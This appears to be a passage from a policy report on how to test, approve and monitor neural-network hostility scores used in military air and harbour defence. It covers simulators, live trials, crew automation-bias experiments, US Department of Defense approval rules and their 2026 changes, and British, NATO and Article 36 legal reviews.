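Taşdemir and Atan acknowledge that they haven't fully tested the network on noisy and incomplete data in real time. They could improve the test considerably without any new data by holding out whole studies and filling the gaps without using the scores. But the test would still measure agreement with other people's opinions, and the 38 experts Taşdemir and Atan asked to rank 20 types of target disagreed substantially about the order.

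## Testing with simulators, live sensors and operators

Suppose a network sounds the alarm two minutes before every attack in the recorded data. On a real ship, the display takes 20 seconds to show the alarm, the officer on watch needs 60 seconds to notice it among other tasks, and checking it takes another 50. The attacker arrives ten seconds before the crew can respond. A test on recordings would miss this delay because it leaves out the display and the crew. Recorded boats also can't react to the crew, whereas a real boat may turn away or speed up when called on the radio.

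Testers can try the whole system in stages. They can start with a simulator, where mistakes do no harm, then connect the network to live sensors while hiding its scores. Next they can run mock attacks with real aircraft or ships, and finally give the system to an ordinary crew.

### Simulation

A simulator generates objects that respond to the crew, and sends their tracks to the network. According to Department of Defense guidance on testing AI, the most realistic simulations run the system's actual software in real time, and any other approach may miss important failures. For example, if a ship's equipment takes two seconds to deliver radar reports, a jet flying at 250 metres a second will be 500 metres from where the network places it. A simulator that delivers the reports instantly would not reproduce this error.

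Testers have to check the simulator too. Under the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.102* (2024), they use it to predict the result of a live test, run the test, correct the simulator and repeat. They may rely on it only for the purpose and conditions they have checked, so checking it against speedboats on calm days doesn't validate it for storms.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) advises testers to compare the spread of simulated and live results as well as their averages. Suppose the simulator predicts that the network will flag an attacking boat at an average distance of 3.2 kilometres, with a standard deviation of 0.4 kilometres. In live runs the average is 3.1 kilometres, but the standard deviation is 1.2. Suppose also that the crew needs the alarm before the boat is within two kilometres, and that the distances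 follow a bell curve. The simulator then predicts that one alarm in 740 will be late, while the live results imply a rate of nearly one in five.

DOT&E, the Pentagon office that oversees operational testing, advises testers to concentrate on whether the simulation as a whole resembles the real system. Even if the simulated boats move realistically and the simulated radar makes realistic errors, a simulator that always keeps the tracks of two crossing boats apart will hide the errors that occur when the real tracking software swaps them.

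The attackers' tactics are the hardest part of a simulation to check, because testers may have no real attack to compare them with, whereas they can compare a simulated radar with a real one. The manual allows simulated threats when real ones aren't available. This is unavoidable, but the test result then depends on a guess about how the enemy would attack.

If the same simulator supplies both the training and the test data, the test can't reveal wrong assumptions built into the simulator. Suppose a programmer makes harmless boats vary their speed but has every attacker hold exactly 15 metres a second. The network can learn to recognise attackers by their steady speed. It will then detect every simulated attacker, however many tests are run, but may miss real ones, whose speed varies with the waves. Biswas and Nene's test has this weakness because their training and test scenes come from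 the same simulation.

A second simulator, written by people who haven't seen the first, would probably not repeat a programmer's mistake in the first. The Department of Defense recommends simulators that the government owns and runs independently of the developers. However, two teams that read the same intelligence report may make the same wrong assumption about tactics, which only live tracks could reveal.

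### Silent running

In silent running, the network scores live traffic, but only the testers see the scores. The crew keeps using the existing system. Live traffic exposes the network to real radar faults, real weather and vessels that nobody thought to simulate.

Silent running measures false alarms well. If the network raises three alarms a day in a harbour for 90 days, the testers have 270 alarms to check. In peacetime almost all of them will be false, and port records usually show what each vessel was doing. The testers can also check boats that worried the crew but that the network scored low. If patrols inspected 12 such boats and found nothing wrong, the low scores were probably correct.

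A 90-day live trial at a harbour can hardly measure how often the network misses attacks. If the harbour is attacked once every five years on average, the chance of an attack during the trial is about 5%. Collecting the 30 attacks needed to show that the network misses no more than 10% would take about 150 years. A ship in a war zone would meet attackers much sooner, but its results might not apply to the harbour.

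Testers can add simulated attackers to the network's copy of the live data to see whether the network detects them among real traffic. But the real boats can't move out of the way of a simulated attacker.

The scores have to stay hidden from the crew, because a crew that acted on them would change what the boats did. So running the system silently for 90 days doesn't show how a crew would respond to the 270 alarms.

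### Exercises with real craft

When friendly crews play the attackers in an exercise, the same boats should also play the harmless traffic. Suppose ten speedboats make 40 runs at a tanker, and sealed orders tell each crew before a run whether to attack or to deliver a harbour pilot. The network flags 18 of the 20 attacks as hostile, but also 15 of the 20 deliveries, because it is mostly recognising speedboats. If fishing boats had played all the harmless vessels, the testers would have missed this error and judged the network nearly perfect.

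Exercises are expensive, so testers often mix real and simulated craft. The Department of Defense calls this live, virtual and constructive testing. For example, two real boats might approach a harbour while a person in a simulator steers a third and software generates 200 ferries and trawlers. The surveillance crew sees all of them on one screen.

Testers can also use cheaper stand-ins for enemy craft. A stand-in has to resemble the enemy in whatever the network measures. A small drone can copy a missile's course, but if it flies at a tenth of the speed, the test is weak evidence of how the network would assess a missile.

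Some runs should include equipment failures. Testers can switch off a returning jet's transponder in one run and the ship's own IFF interrogator in another, since a fault like the one on the Gettysburg affects every aircraft at once.

### Operational tests with ordinary crews

An operational test adds the people who normally use the system. Under the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), testers evaluate an AI model together with the people and equipment around it. They measure accuracy, response time and workload.

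The crew should have its normal workload during the test, because an officer who only had to read hostility scores would probably catch more of the network's errors than the same officer on a normal watch. Liebhaber and Feher report in *Air Threat Assessment* that a warship's combat information centre typically has more than 20 consoles. Its air defence staff listen to radio messages and prepare reports while they watch the aircraft.

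Crews also know they are taking part in a test and expect something to happen. If every two-hour session includes an attack, they will be more alert and suspicious than usual. Testers could instead run 40 full-length watches with attacks in only eight, without telling anybody which eight. This costs far more, but it also shows how often the crew reacts when there is no attack.

### Experiments on machine identifications

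In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to tell their own side's military aircraft from the enemy's. Each person had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. In eight of nine conditions, participants then received advice and could change their answers. The supposed advisers were an AI or a human analyst, and both were described as either extensively tested or still in training. The advice was right half the time, whatever the description.

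The participants changed 23% of their answers. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated chance of a change was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that people who know a little about AI overestimate it.

But changing an answer isn't always a mistake. The participants had correctly identified only 2.65 of five practice aircraft on average, barely better than chance, so it was sensible to accept advice from a system that had supposedly passed extensive tests.

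*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier study. In the easier rounds, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the civilians in 9.0%. These figures include trials in which the advice was right. In trials with wrong advice alone, the estimated rates were 8.3% and 18.2%.

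The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77% of practice aircraft right against the civilians' 52%, but the gap remained after adjusting for this. Its cause is harder to identify because the civilians took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and AI tools had become much more familiar in between. Neither group included air defence crews on watch.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which would make distrust a much bigger problem than deference. The 45% figure is doubtful. The cadets had about 236 × 5 × 4/9 ≈ 524 easy trials with AI advice. Since half the advice was right, the advice should have contradicted the cadets in about 262 of these trials, however skilled they were. Kahn and colleagues say they counted only trials in which the advice contradicted the cadet, but their total is 516. They seem to have included trials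 in which correct advice agreed with the cadet's correct answer, and counted keeping that answer as rejecting the advice.

The cadets changed 8.5% of their answers when told the adviser was well tested and 4.6% when told it was still in training. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-judged trust. The cadets' behaviour was reasonable, but the advice was no better when the adviser was described as well tested. A crew told that its network has passed extensive tests may therefore follow its scores more readily even when they are wrong.

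*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* describes two experiments in which a robot commented at random on people's identifications of threats. The comments reduced accuracy by about 20%. Participants were less willing to reverse a judgement that somebody was a civilian ally than one that somebody was an enemy. If crews behave the same way, a wrong low score for an attacker may mislead them more often than a wrong high score for an airliner. But the participants weren't in danger, and a crew that expects a missile may be misled more often by the high score.

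### The dispute over human and machine error

Biswas and Nene want to remove human supervision because people make mistakes. The best-known example is the Vincennes crew's downing of Flight 655. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis system correctly identified the flight as an airliner and that the crew rejected this identification. The official investigation supports only the weaker claim that the system recorded the flight accurately and the crew misread the data.

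After that shootdown, and the opposite error, when the crew of USS Stark failed to identify a threat, the US Navy paid for research into how officers judge aircraft. Liebhaber and Feher summarise several of these studies, whose participants had an average of three and a half years' experience at sea. Participants used 18 kinds of evidence in total, but typically only six to 13 for any one aircraft. The most important were the aircraft's origin, its IFF reply and intelligence reports.

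The officers first guessed the aircraft's type and then checked whether the evidence fitted. When it didn't, they showed no sign of switching to another type, and in about 36% of these cases they offered an explanation for the odd evidence. An officer who has decided that an airliner is a fighter may therefore explain away its steady climb. A program that reweighs all the evidence at every update wouldn't have this problem.

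The Navy also tested a prototype display with eight expert teams. Using it, the teams picked out more of the critical contacts early and needed less discussion to clarify the situation than with their usual equipment. This is good evidence that computers can help, but the display mainly organised the evidence for the officers rather than judging for them whether a contact was hostile.

Evidence that a program can match the officers' own judgement is weaker. Liebhaber and Feher report a correlation of 0.71 between their rule-based program's threat ratings and those of 17 experienced officers. The significance level they give implies that they calculated the correlation from only about ten aircraft, so the true value could be anywhere from about 0.14 to 0.93. The officers' ratings may also have been wrong.

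The other side points to crews who accept a wrong label, as the Patriot crews did in 2003. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita argue in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024) that such deference can leave people unable to control a system they are supposed to supervise. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera found that people make more of these errors when a machine's accuracy is consistently high than when it varies. Improving the network could therefore make operators less likely to catch its remaining errors.

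People are a little less likely to follow an AI's suggestions when the suggestions are wrong. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants answering difficult questions adopted 77% of the AI's correct suggestions and 61% of its incorrect ones. Trained crews may be less prone to this kind of error. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't, and the evidence of bias was much weaker when experts did a task from their own work.

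Accident reports cannot settle the matter for either side, because investigators study the airliner that a crew shot down, but not the hundreds that correct labels may have saved or the wrong labels that crews ignored. The experiments count both harmful and harmless outcomes, but none of them gave a working air defence crew a neural network's hostility scores. A good network would plausibly reduce errors overall, but nobody has shown that it would.

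### When crew and machine make the same mistake

A human check is most useful when the crew and the network make different mistakes. Suppose 1,000 harmless aircraft approach a ship, and the crew and the network, working separately, would each mistake 50 of them for hostile. The ship fires only if both judge an aircraft hostile. If their errors are unrelated, they will both be wrong about 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 2.5 aircraft on average.

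But some aircraft are harder to identify than others. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 are jets returning fast with dead transponders, and the crew and the network each misjudge 40 of these and ten of the other 900. Each still makes 50 errors. Even if neither influences the other, both will now misjudge, on average, the same 100 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 16 jets and about 0.1 other aircraft.

The network wrongly flags 50 aircraft, and the crew would have judged about 34 of them correctly without it. If the crew defers to the network's assessment in one in five of the cases it would have judged correctly, it makes about seven more errors.

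| Assumption | Harmless aircraft that both call hostile |
|---|---|
| Unrelated errors | 2.5 |
| Both find the same aircraft difficult | 16 |
| The crew also gives in to one wrong label in five | 23 |

The human check still prevents more than half of the network's 50 errors, but a designer who assumed that human and network errors were unrelated would expect it to prevent 95% of them.

Shared errors have the opposite effect for attackers. If the crew and the network each miss ten of 100 attackers, a rule that requires them to agree misses 19 when their errors are unrelated, but only ten when both miss the same ones.

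Experts don't seem to allow for errors they share with an AI. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight but also treated them as independent of what they already knew. On average, the predictions didn't improve the radiologists' performance. An officer who also treated a network's score as independent would take a high score as further confirmation that an object was hostile, even if the officer and the network had both reacted to the same missing IFF reply.

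People can also be less likely to take correct advice when another source agrees with their mistake. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered quiz questions with the help of two AIs. Teams failed to switch to the correct answer 18% of the time when both AIs gave it, and 64.5% of the time when one AI gave it but the other confirmed the team's own wrong answer.

### Planted errors and time pressure

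To separate deference from shared difficulty, testers can plant wrong scores. They show some crews an aircraft without a score, others the same aircraft with a correct score, and others the aircraft with a wrong one. The results might look like this, with invented figures for how many crews call each aircraft hostile:

| Aircraft | No score | Correct low score | Planted high score |
|---|---|---|---|
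| Airliner on its route | 2% | 1% | 12% |
| Returning jet, dead transponder | 40% | 25% | 55% |

The first column shows how hard each aircraft is to identify. The difference between the first and last columns shows how much crews defer to the network, which is 10 percentage points for the airliner and 15 for the jet. Correct scores help a lot with the jet, but if the network usually gets such jets wrong, crews in real operations will mostly face the conditions in the planted column.

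Testers have to plant errors rarely, or the crew will learn to distrust the scores. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, half the advice was wrong, which no armed force would accept from a real system. If the real network misjudges 2% of tracks, testers need 2,500 scored tracks to plant 50 errors at that rate.

Testers should also vary the kind of error the system makes. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* describes a useful design. People searched for mines with a detector that was right in 83% of trials. One version gave six false alarms and 11 misses per 100 trials, and the other gave 12 false alarms and five misses. Because both versions made 17 errors per 100 trials, any difference in behaviour must come from the kind of error. However, half the trials contained a mine, so a harbour test would need attacks in a much smaller share of trials.

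In another design, the crew judges the aircraft before seeing the score. Testers can then count how often the crew abandons a correct judgement after seeing a wrong score. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) takes this measure of automation bias from earlier medical research. Testers should also count how often the crew corrects a wrong judgement after seeing a correct score, because a crew that ignores the network would get a perfect result on the first measure.

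This design can't show whether the crew stops looking for attackers that the network hasn't flagged, because the crew has to look at every aircraft. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that people checking facts online made less effort when an AI was confident. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* reports that people relied too much on a machine's markers when they searched images for rare cancers. Some watches should therefore include an attacker with a planted low score, and the crew should have to find it without a prompt.

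*Stuck on Suggestions* reports that studies disagree about whether time pressure increases automation bias, and that the answer may depend on the task. Horowitz and Kahn's experiment doesn't resolve this because the harder rounds also hid more of the aircraft and always came last. A cleaner test would show crews the same tracks in random order, giving some crews 30 seconds and others three minutes. If planted scores misled 30% of the crews with 30 seconds and 12% of those with three minutes, a human check would offer much less protection when the track is a missile than when it is a slow boat.

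Testers can compare displays in the same way. The officers whom Liebhaber and Feher consulted distrusted numerical threat ratings as falsely precise and preferred "high", "medium" and "low". Words may well make a crew less inclined to defer to the network. But if "high" covers every score above 0.7, the crew can't tell 0.75 from 0.99, which could matter a great deal when it decides whether to fire.

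Testers should plant wrong scores only in a simulator or in an exercise with the weapons disconnected. Afterwards, they should tell the crew which scores were planted, so that nobody goes back on watch with a false idea of how often the network is wrong.

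## Approving a system for use and checking it afterwards

After testing, a senior official has to decide whether a crew may use the network, where, and for which decisions. The United States publishes its rules for this in some detail. They depend more on what the network's score is connected to than on how the network works.

### Which rules apply

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023). It counts a weapon system as autonomous if the system can choose and attack targets by itself once switched on. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. As CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out about the earlier version, the directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a "human in the loop". It calls for "appropriate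 levels of human judgment over the use of force" and also requires a special review by senior officials for some autonomous weapons.

The same hostility score can fall into any of four categories:

| What the score does | Status under the directive | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Tells a surveillance crew which track to look at | Not a weapon system, so not covered | No |
| Cues targets to a weapon crew, who choose among them | Semi-autonomous weapon | No |
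| Triggers a supervised weapon against missiles or drones attacking a crewed ship or base | Autonomous weapon with an exemption | No |
| Triggers a weapon in most other situations | Autonomous weapon | Yes, twice |

A small change can move a system from the first row to the second. If a technician adds the score to the fire control officer's screen, the network becomes part of how a weapon crew finds its targets, even though its weights are unchanged.

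The third row matters most for air defence. The Department of Defense exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed ships and bases against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle one by one, if the intended targets are equipment and not people. A Patriot battery set to fire automatically at missiles would probably qualify. But the exemption depends on the intended target, and in 2003 Patriot classified two allied jets as missiles.

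Biswas and Nene's design has no supervising officer. If an American force built it and connected it to guns, it would fall into the last row.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) argues that people still picture an autonomous weapon as a drone or a missile, even though the software that commands it increasingly makes the decision to strike. It proposes that any software that can select and engage targets by itself should count as an autonomous weapon. This follows from the directive's own definition, which doesn't mention hardware. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) also favours updating the definitions over replacing them.

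Neither proposal covers a score that is officially advisory but that the crew nearly always follows. An approver can measure how often crews follow wrong scores by planting errors and counting how many the crews reject. If crews with 30 seconds to decide reject only one wrong high score in ten, the human check removes only 10% of the network's false alarms. The network then has to be almost as accurate as one that fires without human approval, whatever its official category.

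### What evidence the rules require

A surveillance score that the directive does not cover still needs an operational test, because Manual 5000.101 covers AI-enabled defence systems in general. The Department of Defense requires independent test data that the developers never see. These data must represent real operations, include both familiar and unfamiliar examples, and have "no common instance" with the data used in development.

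Requiring test instances to differ from training instances is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because two radar records made ten seconds apart are different instances of nearly the same scene. An approver should therefore ask for test data that shares no attacks with the training data.

Under the manual, testers also get access to the training data and the model, which they need to look for near-copies. Two short documents go with the test plan. A data card describes where the data came from and how people labelled them, and a model card describes what the network can do, where it fails and what it is for. Testers have to find out whether the crew can predict what the system will do, notice when it goes wrong, and react in time. The testers also have to try attacking the network, for example by feeding it misleading data.

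The manual concentrates on supervised learning and excludes generative AI. If a developer added a language model to explain each score in a sentence, the manual would cover the score but not the explanation, even though the explanation may persuade the crew more than the score does.

The department's two 2025 guidebooks on developmental testing (testing done while engineers can still change the design) add practical advice on tasks such as dividing data and checking simulators. Neither the guidebooks nor the manual sets a pass mark for a hostility score. The directive calls for a standard of testing that matches the possible consequences of an unintended engagement, and each programme has to turn this into numbers. It should do so before the test, because an official who first learns that the network flags one airliner in 2,000 as hostile, and then has to decide whether that is acceptable,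 will be under pressure to say yes.

For an autonomous weapon that needs senior review, the Department of Defense lists what the reviewers must verify. Before development, they check among other things that the weapon will finish each engagement within the time and area its commander intends, or else stop or ask the operator. They also check that the design takes account of the risk to anything that isn't a target. Before fielding, they check that:

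- tests under realistic conditions, including enemy countermeasures, have assessed how the system performs
- trained operators can understand the display and switch functions on and off
- engineers can reprogram the system fast enough to correct unintended behaviour
- somebody is monitoring changes in the surroundings, the input data and the way crews use the system
- lawyers have completed their review

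These requirements are sensible, but most of them can be met to very different degrees. The directive defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission, and it rules out reaching the lowest possible risk by never engaging. Setting a threshold involves the same trade-off and raises the same question of who decides what is acceptable.

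### Who signs

Three officials must approve an autonomous weapon before development: the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The weapon needs a second approval before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research and engineering. The director of operational testing approves test plans for major programmes and evaluates the results, but doesn't sign either approval.

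The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Section 1061 of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* requires the Pentagon to notify the congressional defence committees of any waiver within 30 days, with the reason, a description of the weapon and the expected duration.

Systems in the other three rows of the table go through ordinary procurement. For an exempt weapon, someone must document why it is exempt before development and again before fielding. A score for a surveillance crew, the use that seems furthest from a weapon, doesn't require even that documentation. On the Vincennes, however, a wrong label from a crew member with no authority to fire contributed to the judgment that an airliner was hostile.

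### What reopens the decision

An approved autonomous weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, mission, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially from what the reviewers approved. The directive doesn't define "substantially", so it is unclear when a network that engineers retrain often would need another review.

Suppose engineers retrain the system every month, and each new version raises the false alarm rate by 5%. Nobody would call a 5% change substantial, but after a year the rate is 1.05<sup>12</sup> ≈ 1.8 times the original, so a harbour that started with three false alarms a day now has more than five. Engineers should compare each new version with the one that the officials approved, as well as last month's.

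Biswas and Nene propose a network that retrains itself after each missed attack. Under a rule like this, the network would lose its approval after the first miss, because the tested version would no longer be in service.

### The changes of 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which requires the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) interprets the memorandum as shifting priority from cautious governance to speed of adoption. The memorandum calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but it also requires "testing, evaluation, validation, and verification" and gives officials 120 days to submit standard methods for these.

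The 90 days ended on 3 September. No revised directive seems to have been published by early December, so nobody outside the government can say what it will require on testing, and the 2023 text remains the best guide. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that a new Pentagon command for drones and other uncrewed systems should begin operating by October 2027. Her account of the command's deadlines doesn't mention the directive.

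Senator Ruben Gallego objected to the timetable a week after the memorandum. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, he warned that cutting safeguards or hurrying reviews could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026). He also argued that an ally could respond to a bad accident by denying the United States the use of its bases or airspace, which gives enemies a reason to trick a hastily fielded system into causing an accident. Gallego asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire resulting from the recommendations of AI decision aids. That question matters for hostility scores because the present directive doesn't cover a decision aid that isn't part of a weapon system.

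Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed want to put the reviews into law. Their bill, the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), copies much of the directive's wording but makes each approval expire after three years. An expiry date would catch gradual changes that never seem large enough to report. Expiry alone would be slow, though. If drone technology really advances every six weeks, as the British government has said, it would advance 26 times before an approval expired.

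The bill also extends the reviews to "artificial intelligence capabilities", which could include a purely advisory score. But its exceptions include autonomous and semi-autonomous systems that aren't weapon systems, so it is unclear whether the reviews would cover such a score.

A second exception is more worrying. The bill exempts supervised weapons that fire at equipment, such as missiles or drones, to stop "time-critical or saturation attacks". The directive has a similar exemption, but only for weapons that defend a crewed base or ship, and the bill drops that condition. Under the directive, exempt weapons skip the senior review but still need rigorous tests. The bill doesn't require tests for them, because its testing rules apply only to systems covered by its general policy. If a future directive dropped the testing requirement, the bill wouldn't restore it for the kind of air defence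 system that has shot down friendly aircraft.

### Faster fielding or fuller tests

*Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a September Pentagon memo told reviewers to treat delays in approving counter-drone equipment as an operational risk. The memo also called for a single process to cut cybersecurity approvals from months to days or weeks for systems already "tested" and "validated". A joint task force is to store technical data and hazard assessments so that reviewers can reuse them.

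A corrected version followed on 5 November. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that officials must now record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force. Completed legal reviews go to the Pentagon's general counsel through the task force's legal adviser. The corrected version also omits a line about coordinating the fielding review with a deputy general counsel. Vincent gives no reason for the change.

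The case for quick approval is strong where attacks are frequent. If a base is attacked twice a month, and its crew misses four attacks in ten alone but would miss only two in ten with the network, six more months of testing would cover 12 attacks and lead to 12 × 0.2 = 2.4 additional expected misses. At a harbour with the same miss rates but only one attack every five years, the same delay would add 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 expected misses. The longer test is therefore acceptable at the harbour but may not be at the base.

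This calculation assumes that the network reduces misses, which the test is supposed to establish. It also leaves out the friendly aircraft that a faulty network might help to shoot down. A form that records only the risk of inaction likewise omits the harm a faulty system could do, and it makes officials explain refusing a bad system but not approving one. A fairer form would have one column for attacks missed during the delay and another for harmless objects the system is expected to misidentify in the same period.

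CSIS makes a better argument for speed. It contends that indefinite caution carries its own risks, because Russia is learning from autonomous systems it already uses in Ukraine. But it recommends that American forces begin experimenting in their own exercises and systematically evaluate how the systems behave and where they fail, which would give the approver more evidence.

Officials can also approve uses one at a time, so the choice is less stark than the dispute suggests. At the base under attack, they could give the score to the surveillance crew after a short test, keep logging the results, and wait for fuller evidence before connecting the system to a weapon. The limit on use has to be enforced, because a crew in the middle of a raid will be tempted to fire based on a score it was cleared to use only for deciding where to look.

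### Britain, NATO and Article 36

JSP 936, the British defence ministry's 2024 policy on dependable AI, applies to AI throughout defence, from office software to drones, and not just to weapons. An advisory hostility score would therefore come under it and need a risk assessment and a named senior officer answerable for responsible use. This makes the policy a better fit for hostility scores than the American directive. But a policy this broad has to be general, and it doesn't set a maximum false alarm rate either.

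NATO adopted principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021, including lawfulness, traceability and reliability, but each member approves its own weapons. When members fight together, a ship may receive a "suspect" label for a track from another country's network over a data link and act on it, even though the ship's own government has never examined that network. Allies could reduce this danger by attaching the source of each label and the software version to the track.

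Separately, Article 36 of Additional Protocol I obliges a state that develops or acquires a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Britain is bound by the protocol. The United States never ratified it, but reviews the legality of its weapons under its own rules. For weapons that go to senior review, the directive requires a preliminary legal review before development and a full one before fielding.

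Article 36 doesn't settle whether software that only advises a crew is a means of warfare. A government could reasonably decide that a score is not one if a harbour patrol uses it to choose which boat to inspect. That position is much harder to defend when the score goes to the officer who decides what to shoot.

Lawyers also can't do the review from a description of the software alone. A weapon isn't unlawful simply because it sometimes errs, but the law prohibits weapons that can't be directed at a specific military target. Whether a network helps or hinders a crew in directing a weapon at such a target depends on its error rates where the crew will use it. Lawyers who have seen results only from the open sea know little about how it would perform beside a ferry terminal. They need the test results broken down by type of object, just as the approver does.

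### Checks after fielding

Even a good test covers a limited period and a limited set of attackers, so the directive requires monitoring after fielding, and the manual requires a plan stating which events will trigger new tests. The Department of Defense also tells testers to support automatic alerts, timely detection of changes in the data, and a way to return to an earlier version or a safer mode.

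All of this depends on a complete log. For each update of each track, the system should store the input data, the score, the network version, the threshold and base rate in use, what the screen showed, and what the crew did. If 1,000 vessels a day each spend an hour in view of a radar that updates every ten seconds, the log gains 360,000 entries a day. At 200 bytes per entry, a year of entries takes up about 26 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory card.

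Storing only the alarms would save little and would leave out every attacker the system missed. A full log is also valuable after an accident. Without the data recorded by the Vincennes's computers, investigators could not have established that Flight 655 had been climbing.

People then have to find out what the objects were. With three alarms a day, an analyst can investigate all of them. The analyst should also check a random sample of tracks that set off no alarm, along with any that worried the crew. In the invented harbour test, pilot boats caused 60 of the 90 false alarms. An analyst who only counted the alarms might miss this, but would notice it within a week or two by sorting them by type of vessel.

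Counting false alarms is also a slow way to detect distribution shift. In the harbour example, harmless boats average 8 metres a second, with a standard deviation of 2, and any boat faster than 14 sets off the alarm. If 1,000 harmless boats pass each week, about 1.4 of them set it off by chance. If their average speed rises to 8.5, the expected number of false alarms rises to about three a week. But three or more would occur in roughly one week out of six even without the rise, so a week with three gives the crew little reason to suspect a shift.

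The change shows up immediately in the average speed. For 1,000 independent boats, the average has a typical random error of 2/√1,000 ≈ 0.06 metres a second, so a rise of 0.5 is about eight times the typical error. If the 1,000 trips come from 100 boats that each keep to their own speed, the typical error is 0.2 and the rise is less conclusive, but a second or third week of data would probably show whether it is real. Software can make the same comparison for every input, including the share of friendly aircraft that answer IFF.

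Such comparisons can't show that attackers have changed their tactics, since the data may contain no attackers. To detect such changes, the force needs intelligence about attacks elsewhere and regular exercises in which friendly crews copy those attacks.

The crew has to be told about faults quickly, which didn't happen on the Gettysburg. The warning should appear on the screen next to the scores it affects and state the consequence, for example that IFF replies have been unreliable since 18:40 and a missing reply is therefore not evidence of hostility. Crews should also know the network's permanent weaknesses, such as its trouble with pilot boats.

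Going back to an earlier version is useful in an emergency, but it isn't always safe. If engineers repaired the IFF equipment after the old network was trained, that network still gives too little weight to a missing IFF reply. The old version needs a quick test with the current sensors before anybody relies on it.

### Retesting after a change

The directive requires new testing when a system changes, to make sure that critical safety features still work. How much to repeat depends on the change:

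| Change | What testers should repeat |
|---|---|
| Retrained network | All tests on recorded data, compared track by track with the approved version |
| New radar or tracking software | Tests with degraded sensors, then silent running |
| New harbour or region | Silent running on local traffic, a new base rate, and a check of the legal review |
| New threshold or base rate | False alarms and misses, recalculated from the log |
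| Score newly shown to a weapon crew | Tests with ordinary crews, including planted errors |

Retraining calls for the full set of tests because its effects are hard to predict. According to the manual, training twice on the same data can produce different networks. Comparing totals can miss this difference, because two versions that each miss three of 30 recorded attacks may miss different ones. A crew that had learned to watch for the old network's mistakes would then be watching for the wrong ones.

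Independent test data also become less reliable with repeated use, because developers who see the test results for every new version may end up fitting the network to the test. The manual calls for testers to keep enlarging the independent set, and the log of live traffic is the obvious source of new data.

Testers can retest a modified system only if they know it has changed. In NSPM-11, the White House requires agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify a system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. The rule is mainly meant to prevent a supplier from switching a system off, but it should also stop a contractor from quietly sending a retrained network to a ship at sea.

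### What an approver should ask for

An official who has to approve a hostility score should ask for the following, in writing:

- A definition of the score that names the hostile acts, what they threaten and the time limit.
- The permitted use: who sees the score, what they may do because of it, and whether any weapon can act on it without them.
- The area, season, types of traffic and kinds of attack for which the developers claim that it works.
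- A list of the attacks in the training data, with the source of each label and how certain it is.
- Proof that no attack, and no copy or near-copy of one, appears in both the training data and the test data.
- The pass marks, with the date on which somebody fixed them and the name of that person.
- False alarms per day and the share of attacks missed, separately for each type of object and attack, with the number of independent cases behind every figure.
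- The warning time before each detected attack, measured up to the moment when the crew could respond.
- A table comparing scores with outcomes at the base rate expected in use, and the name of the person who may change that rate.
- Results with missing IFF replies, misaligned radar, swapped tracks and objects of unfamiliar types.
- Results for ordinary crews with a normal workload: without the score, with correct scores, and with planted wrong ones.
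- A comparison with the existing system and with a simple formula on the same tracks.
- The legal review, including the test results that the lawyers saw.
- The monitoring plan: what the system logs, who reviews it and how often, and how crews hear about faults.
- The changes that will suspend the approval, the date on which it expires, and the name of the person who can switch the system off.
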